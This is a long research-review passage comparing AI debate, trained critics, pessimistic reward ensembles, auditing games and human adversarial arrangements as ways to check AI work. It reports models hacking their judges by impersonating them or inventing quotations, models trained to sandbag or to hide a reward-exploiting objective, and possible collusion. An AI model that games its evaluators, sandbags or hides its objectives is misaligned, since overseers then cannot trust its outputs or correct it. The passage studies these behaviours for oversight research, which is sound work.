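Elasky and colleagues' results also support using a good single checker. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so the critic would have done about as well deciding alone. A separate judge is most useful when the critic might be dishonest, and these critics had no reason to mislead anyone.

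### Debaters who exploit cognitive biases

Even a judge who tries to assess the evidence may respond to how a debater presents it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this with debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one of them used a style meant to exploit a bias:

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of information the judge met early;
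- extra length;
- logical fallacies;
- technical or legal jargon.

Each of 369 people read one debate, without the original story, and chose a suspect. On average, the four styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them, whether or not that debater was right. The effects were all in the same direction, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment may overstate how much such rhetoric matters in ordinary debates. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. They also told the debaters which style to use, so the results don't show whether models would learn these methods on their own. The researchers did not compare the debates with a lone adviser, who could use the same rhetoric unchallenged.

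Recognising the manipulation seemed to help. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using it, and 48% of those people chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. People who are better at solving mysteries may also pay more attention to physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to focus on it would help.

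Speaking order may have mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the truthful debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between debates between models in which the sides took turns and those in which they spoke simultaneously.

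### Acting only on confident verdicts

None of these eight studies compares an opposed pair with a deliberately cautious checker. The nearest evidence comes from discarding verdicts the judge was unsure about. This differs from using a conservative checker because the judge still relies on a debate and is equally cautious about both answers.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, about 88% of human verdicts were right. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. For every 100 questions, the rule therefore removed about 8 of the 12 wrong verdicts and 27 of the 88 right ones. Verdicts after debates were more accurate than those after consultancies at every threshold.

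The same rule worked less well for Carro and colleagues. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised human accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 left 27.6% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

Demanding near certainty may not solve the problem either. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. A maintainer who can tolerate only a 1% risk therefore can't rely on a judge's stated confidence without measuring how often confident verdicts are wrong.

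## Training a model against one judge or against a critic

Most of the experiments above used existing models as advisers, without training them to win. Training is a harder test, because it makes a model produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge approves by mistake.

Suppose a judge approves 70% of a coding agent's ordinary patches, but approves every patch that comes with a confident note saying a reviewer has already checked it. Before training, the agent adds such a note to 1% of its patches, so a test of the judge would barely detect the weakness. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of patch in proportion to their approval rates, about half of the patches will carry the note after 13 rounds, and about 99% after 26. If a critic can push the approval rate for patches with the note below 70%, training will make them rarer.

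In early work on training debaters, Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that judges decide more accurately after hearing debaters trained to win. But the experimenters assigned the answers that debaters defended, half of them wrong, so the study could not show whether training improves a model's own answers.

### Adding a critic to the training

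Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. In a second version, it also read a critique, and in a third, both a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. Another run used no judge and rewarded the model for matching the true answer, which shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

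In the versions with a critic, one model learned both roles. The proposer got a share *r* of the judge's eight votes, and the critic got the remaining 1 − *r*. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. The critic and the rebuttal exist to make the reward more accurate.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *a* be the number of right answers accepted, *b* the number of wrong answers rejected, *c* the false acceptances and *d* the false rejections. The coefficient is

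(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers, 75 of them right.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
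| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.58 | 0.24 |

By the end, the model's reward is much higher, but its answers are no better. Similarly, in the baseline, reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and held there.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
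|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the critic added 2.11 percentage points to accuracy, and true answers added 4.67. The ratio of these gains is the 45% of the performance gap that Kenton and colleagues say debate recovered. That percentage is imprecise. If accuracy with the critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be only 23%. The uncertainty is also greater than the statistics indicate, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run.

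The lack of a later decline may matter more than the two extra points. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

### What the models learned

In the baseline, the model learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge accepted one solution with a wrong answer that included the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the game. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

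Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems. A model trained on true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was smaller for models trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a habit from even a few exploitable problems and use it everywhere.

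With a critic present, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a few votes but seldom a majority. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it nothing.

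The rewards overrode other instructions too. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This happened even without a critic, but the critic again helped the judge stay accurate. This is a mild test, because a model may not drop a hidden goal as readily as an instruction. Kenton and colleagues also warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

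Simpler changes to the baseline did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the model write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell more steeply.

### A weaker judge needs the rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems itself, so it depended more on the advisers. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable with a critic and a rebuttal. Training with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critic.

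The rebuttal made no difference for the normal judge. Replies also added little in most experiments with untrained models, where the advisers had less practice at misleading the judge. The weakened judge faced a critic that had learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem, so a rebuttal helped more.

The proposer's rebuttals were unimpressive, with capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides.

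### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can also hack a judge. In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. When a judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, the proposer can no longer learn from its verdicts which answers to give.

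The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it speaks, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by giving the critic a word limit and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

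A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A mistake that takes 300 words to explain may go unreported, and the proposer can then learn to make that kind of mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking by default, unless the designers restrict the players.

Training a critic to classify solutions correctly may not be enough to teach it to convince the judge. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for correct classifications learned to make them reasonably well. When it was instead rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Either the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

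According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse.

A proposer can improve while its judge deteriorates. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to pressure it into rejecting answers, it accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If three quarters of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 82.5% to 45%. But a right answer is now three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to solve the problem. Such a judge can be tolerable in training but useless for making decisions, because a maintainer who relied on it would reject 70% of sound patches.

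Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the difficulty of the problems. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), apparently to leave room for improvement. When few answers are wrong, a critic has few real faults to find, so rhetoric may be the easiest way to increase its reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak, and the word limit made rhetoric less effective. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

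In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, untrained critics mainly helped judges withhold reward from bad answers. They suggest labelling a small sample of answers to check where the critic is better than the judge, and using debate only there. Developers would have to repeat that check during training, because a critic that starts out informative may not remain informative.

### Whether the critic needs training

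Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in work from the research group Arcadia Alignment, found that an ordinary critic provided nearly all the benefit of an optimised one. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof problems, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They imitated training the proposer by picking the best-scoring solution from a random batch, and training the critic by picking the most damaging critique.

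On the programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect. A critic also reduced judge hacking on the formal proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer as much room to think as a full debate takes did not explain the gains on the programming problems and puzzles, but it did better than debate on the proofs.

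Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques were more likely to include an input that made the program fail. It hurt on a problem where even the strongest critiques included no such input.

One of the successes also shows how little the judge may check. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. According to the critique, the program gave 6 for a tree with a centre and two end points, when the correct answer was 4. The judge's confidence in the program was 59% after a weaker critique and zero after this one. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5: one step from the centre to the first end point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other. An equally confident false calculation would presumably have persuaded the judge to reject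 a correct program.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged over them. Choosing the harshest critique added little in most settings. Averaging reduces the influence of any single misleading objection, whereas choosing the harshest critique may favor misleading ones.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Selection can only choose among answers a model already gives, while training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem. A fixed critic might be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture learning across problems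 and may not have applied enough optimisation pressure for a better critic to matter. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes made several false accusations before finding a real fault, which made the judge suspicious.

### Rewarding the lowest score

Developers often train a model using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. To make the reward harder to exploit, they can take a conservative approach that uses no critic: they train several reward models and use the lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one of the reward models does not overestimate the answer. A checker that acts on the highest plausible estimate of harm relies on the same reasoning.

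Suppose each of five reward models has a 20% chance of overrating a faulty answer and a 10% chance of underrating a sound one, independently of the others. All five overrate a faulty answer only 0.03% of the time, but at least one underrates a sound answer 41% of the time, so the rule discourages many good answers. Training also pushes the model toward the faulty answers that fool all five reward models, and there would be about three of these among 10,000 different faulty answers.

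Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recount how this approach developed. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine scores from an ensemble of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They found that the last two, which are more pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that ensembles help, but that the lowest score can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

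Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions or approximations of one formula. In it, an adversary can shift weight towards the lower scores but is penalised for doing so, more heavily when the parameter β is larger. The resulting reward is −β log(average of e<sup>−score/β</sup>). When β is very large, this is the average score. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the rule that penalises disagreement.

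Suppose eight reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. The average score is 0.8 and the lowest is 0.

| β | Reward under the exact formula | Average minus the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

The penalty works well when caution is mild. When caution is extreme, the penalty can push the reward below every score in the ensemble, lower than any weighted average of them could be. Using the lowest score as the reward avoids this problem but ignores the other nine models' scores. According to Hahami and colleagues, this method suits cases in which the reward model could be wrong by any amount.

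### Recent tests of pessimism

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared several remedies using the same training software, prompts and small language model. They measured success with a reward model that was not used in training. The table shows each method's largest improvement over the untrained model.

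| Training method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| PPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.20 |
| GRPO, another standard algorithm | 1.27 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.94 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

The worst-case reward method, which is closely related to the lowest-score rule, uses one reward model and assumes that its scores may be off by up to a certain total amount. It did worse than taking no precautions.

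Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0, and the scores may be off by 2 in total. The worst case for any policy is that its most frequent answer is overrated. The safest policy by this standard gives each answer half the time, which ignores which one scored higher. Wang and colleagues' method instead minimises regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the true scores. It gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time, which is still cautious but uses the ranking.

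These results count against heavy pessimism but aren't conclusive. The trained model had only half a billion parameters, the measure of success was itself a reward model, and the winning method was the researchers' own. The table also omits the rule of taking an ensemble's lowest score, which other researchers are still developing. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies that rule to a method that trains a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

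Averaging several evaluators' scores gives weaker protection than using the lowest score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average judgement of four language models, including itself, at first became better at school mathematics, but with longer training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a model trained on an ensemble's average quickly finds answers that fool some members but not all. Using the lowest score would block those answers. The same paper finds that another kind of caution, conservative training on a fixed set of data, can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new answers.

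Combining evaluators' scores cannot remove an error that all of them make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of an ensemble's error remains after averaging. If ten evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent evaluators would. Suppose a model picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality on average by at most 3.0 with one evaluator, 1.0 with ten independent ones and 2.3 with the ten correlated ones.

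### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained one copy of a model against a critic and another against the lowest score of an ensemble. Kenton and colleagues used a single judge model in their main comparison, and Wang and colleagues had no critic. The two studies' results are not comparable because one experiment measured correct answers to mathematics problems and the other measured scores from a reward model.

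The two remedies could also fail on different answers. A critic can point out a fault that no evaluator would detect unaided, but it can also invent one. An ensemble has no critic with an incentive to invent faults, but its lowest score stays high if every member misses the same fault. A direct test could start from Kenton and colleagues' baseline, replace the eight votes of one judge with votes from several different judge models, and reward the proposer according to the least favourable vote. Both versions would need the same computing power, and training would need to continue well past the point where the baseline's accuracy begins to fall.

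## Red teams, devil's advocates and adversarial collaboration

Organisations often give people opposing roles to find mistakes. These roles resemble those of advocates in court and of trained proposers and critics, but many of the arrangements settle disputes differently. In some, neither side has to persuade a judge, because the organisers already know the right answer or the rivals have agreed on a test. In others, a side can win through prestige or persistence even if it is wrong.

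### Auditing games

An auditing game measures how often auditors miss problems in a model. A red team, playing the adversary, plants problems in models by training them. A blue team then looks for the problems without knowing what the red team did.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams investigated a model whose objective was to exploit errors in its reward, and which had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing tools. But all four examined a model with a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how often they would have flagged a harmless one.

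*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both kinds of error. A model is sandbagging if it hides what it can do, for example by underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. The red team trained two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and could give any of them odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

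Each sandbagger had a secret password that restored its full ability, and on at least one test it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without. This left little room to dispute which models were sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and at most 50% confident that any harmless model was one. A referee also rated how clear the team's evidence was, and every accusation needed at least 4 out of 7.

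| Phase | What the blue team could do | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, try different prompts, inspect the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. It would have done better to call all five models harmless, since three were. Outside a game, readers of the team's report would have seen four models named as suspects and couldn't have known that three of the accusations were false.

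In the second phase, the blue team found the sandbagger it had missed. Training on a single correct answer brought out both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any.

One blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often auditors make each kind of error. The red team also directly trained models to sandbag. Models that learn to sandbag by accident, or that reason about when to do it, could be easier or harder to detect.

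People can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the model from Marks and colleagues' game, and *AuditBench* extends the approach to models with many different hidden behaviours. Similar games could supply a comparison missing from oversight research. A maintainer could mix faulty patches with sound ones, give the same set to an opposed pair and to a conservative checker, and count how many faulty patches each accepts and how many sound ones each rejects.

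### An opposing team with its own slant

In 1976, the US government set outside experts against its own intelligence analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that official estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. At its urging, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Bush, let three outside groups, which became known as Team B, examine the analysts' data to see whether it supported different conclusions. Two groups dealt with technical questions and one with Soviet objectives.

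*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) reviewed the procedure without judging whose estimates were right. The committee found that the technical groups had contributed constructively, with give and take on both sides. But the group on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion, and the committee concluded that the group's composition had predetermined the outcome. Members of the advisory board that had criticised the estimates had helped choose the team.

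The debate was also unequal, because the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face prestigious and articulate opponents. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), those present included two generals and Team B's leader, Richard Pipes. No independent judge ruled on the dispute, and garbled, one-sided details leaked to the press.

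The committee found that the government's analysts held a wide range of views, although the Team B exercise treated them as "doves". They therefore did not have the opposite bias to Team B's, and an opposing team can correct a bias only if the first team has one. Suppose that neutral analysts correctly estimate that a country will build 100 missiles, and a team chosen for its alarming views estimates 160. A reader who averages the two estimates will expect 130 and would have been more accurate without the second team.

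Gary Hart, a senator on the committee, went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He also objected to its apparent goal of a worst-case analysis. He argued that such an analysis has value, but that the official estimate should give the Director's best judgement of what is likely to happen. The same distinction matters for a conservative checker, because a maintainer who mistakes its worst-case risk for a best estimate and adds a further safety margin allows for the same danger twice.

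The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later concluded from declassified records that almost all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. The committee had earlier judged some of them valid, especially on technical matters. It still favoured outside reviews of intelligence estimates, but wanted the review groups to be broadly representative and their work to be monitored more closely.

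### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone appointed to argue against the view a group favours. The group makes the decision, and its judgement is the only safeguard against bad arguments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk reviewed research on the practice in 1990 and found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

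Someone who sincerely disagrees may help more than a devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some groups, another person argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was the dissenter's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance, and the dissenter's were identical in both versions. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

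Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In their own study, they varied whether people knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's opinion. Sincere dissent led people to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. Since this included the advocate who was known to believe the assigned position, playing the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent even when the opinion is real.

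These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a sincere dissenter. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a group that produces more and better ideas will not necessarily make the right decision.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that real disagreement stimulates people's thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. Business Standard's *Book Extract* says that an appointed advocate has little incentive to press an unpopular case and often lets the consensus win.

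An AI critic that is rewarded for every rejection has a strong incentive to argue its case, but its disagreement carries no information by itself. Suppose that 20% of patches are faulty, and that a sincere reviewer objects to 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. This reviewer's objection raises the chance of a fault to 64% before the maintainer has read the reasons. An objection from a critic that objects to every patch leaves the chance at 20%. A listener can therefore have good reason to take a sincere dissenter more seriously than a rewarded one, even when both use the same words.

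One way to get sincere dissent is to choose people who already disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had different preferences before the discussion. They add that this benefit breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. With AI systems, a designer could have several models assess a patch independently, then use one that rated it faulty as the critic instead of ordering a model to object.

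### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with conflicting theories design a study together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend a procedure along these lines:

1. The rivals agree on a first study. Each tries to identify results that would change their mind, at least to some extent, and says how they would interpret an unwelcome result.
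2. A trusted colleague, the arbiter, records these predictions so that nobody can later misremember them.
3. The arbiter collects the data and keeps control of it.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
5. The rivals and the arbiter publish together. If the rivals still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of limited length. If one refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

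The arbiter settles disputes about procedure but does not rule on which theory is right. Rhetoric has less influence than in a debate because both sides have to say what the evidence would mean before they see it.

Kahneman and Hertwig used the method to study a well-known mistake. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that the mistake could disappear if people instead estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. He thought it had persisted in Kahneman's earlier tests partly because of the word "and", since some people might take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He proposed the clearer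 wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted it but predicted that the mistake would persist.

Mellers, as arbiter, ran three experiments in which different people judged each description. The table shows their average estimates for Linda. The mistake is present when an estimate for women who are both is statistically significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers. It appears in every case except "and are" in the second experiment.

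| Experiment | Bank tellers | Both, worded with "and" | Both, worded with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people also estimated the size of one unrelated group | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no unrelated group (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five unrelated groups, ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. A judge asked to name a winner could have chosen either man, depending on which experiment came last. Neither had expected the result to depend on whether people were also thinking about other groups. Each conceded something, but they still disagreed about the explanation based on ambiguous wording. Kahneman thought two of the experiments had conclusively refuted it, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out a subtler role for it.

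Partial concessions like these are common. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated answers. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were high quality. The survey probably gives too favourable a picture, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project.

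The Cogitate consortium applied adversarial collaboration to theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. Proponents of both theories helped design the experiments and co-authored the resulting paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* explains that independent laboratories collected the data.

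*Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the outcome. Proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory, along with a neutral group, first agreed on what would count as passing or failing. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people using three methods. Neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a stimulus disappeared. The researchers found no such burst, although the same sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find either.

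The rewards in a constant-sum debate can't show that both sides were wrong. Cogitate's rules allowed for that result but did not force anyone to abandon a theory. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

A failed prediction may do little damage to a theory that didn't depend on it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration, explains how the method can lead to such weak tests. Every theory needs a prediction for each experiment, so the rivals may settle on a peripheral one. Some theories may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, which leaves their proponents with little confidence in it. Code review is easier in this respect. If a proposer and a critic agree that the patched function must return an empty list when it receives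 one, the maintainer can run it and act on the result without a theory to explain a failure.

### When no test is available soon

Adversarial collaboration is harder when the decisive evidence lies decades away. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were specialists in relevant fields. Over eight weeks they exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives each group's median answers:

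| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start of the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end of the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

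The discussion may not have caused even the small movement on the main question, since many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The remaining disagreement was not simply due to a lack of effort or understanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

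The groups disagreed mainly about how fast the world would change after powerful AI arrived, and about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Few events before 2030 would settle these disagreements. One of the strongest test questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups' median members.

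The project still helped show where the participants disagreed, which could be useful to someone deciding what evidence to collect. But a maintainer who waited for a proposer and a critic to agree might never merge anything, so an opposed pair needs a judge or a test that can end the dispute without their agreement.

### Auditors with money at stake

Developers of advanced AI may soon have to undergo outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would stop developers from judging their own work and would create a profession of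 outside experts.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that approved too readily might attract more customers than a strict one. LawAI instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake.

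Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year and promises to pay up to $1 billion if the developer's system causes harm. Leaving aside its other costs and smaller claims, the insurer makes money on average if the chance of a full claim is below 1% a year and loses money if it is higher. An auditor paid the same $10 million as a fee keeps it whatever the risk, unless someone later holds the auditor responsible. The insurer also has a reason not to refuse everyone, because it earns nothing from developers it turns away, whereas a checker penalised only for false acceptances has no such reason.

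The interests of the insurer and the developer are only partly opposed. They bargain over the price, but both gain if the developer makes its system safer, and the insurer can offer a lower premium in return. If the law makes insurance compulsory, an insurer can also put pressure on the developer by refusing cover, although the developer can look for another insurer that is less cautious or less well informed.

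The insurer is cautious only about its own losses. If the harm in the example were $100 billion, the insurer would still pay only $1 billion, so it would still break even at a 1% annual risk. The average damage would then be $1 billion a year, of which the insurer would bear $10 million. Someone else would have to set a stricter threshold for disasters larger than any insurer can pay for.

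## Errors both sides share, and designs that combine opposition with caution

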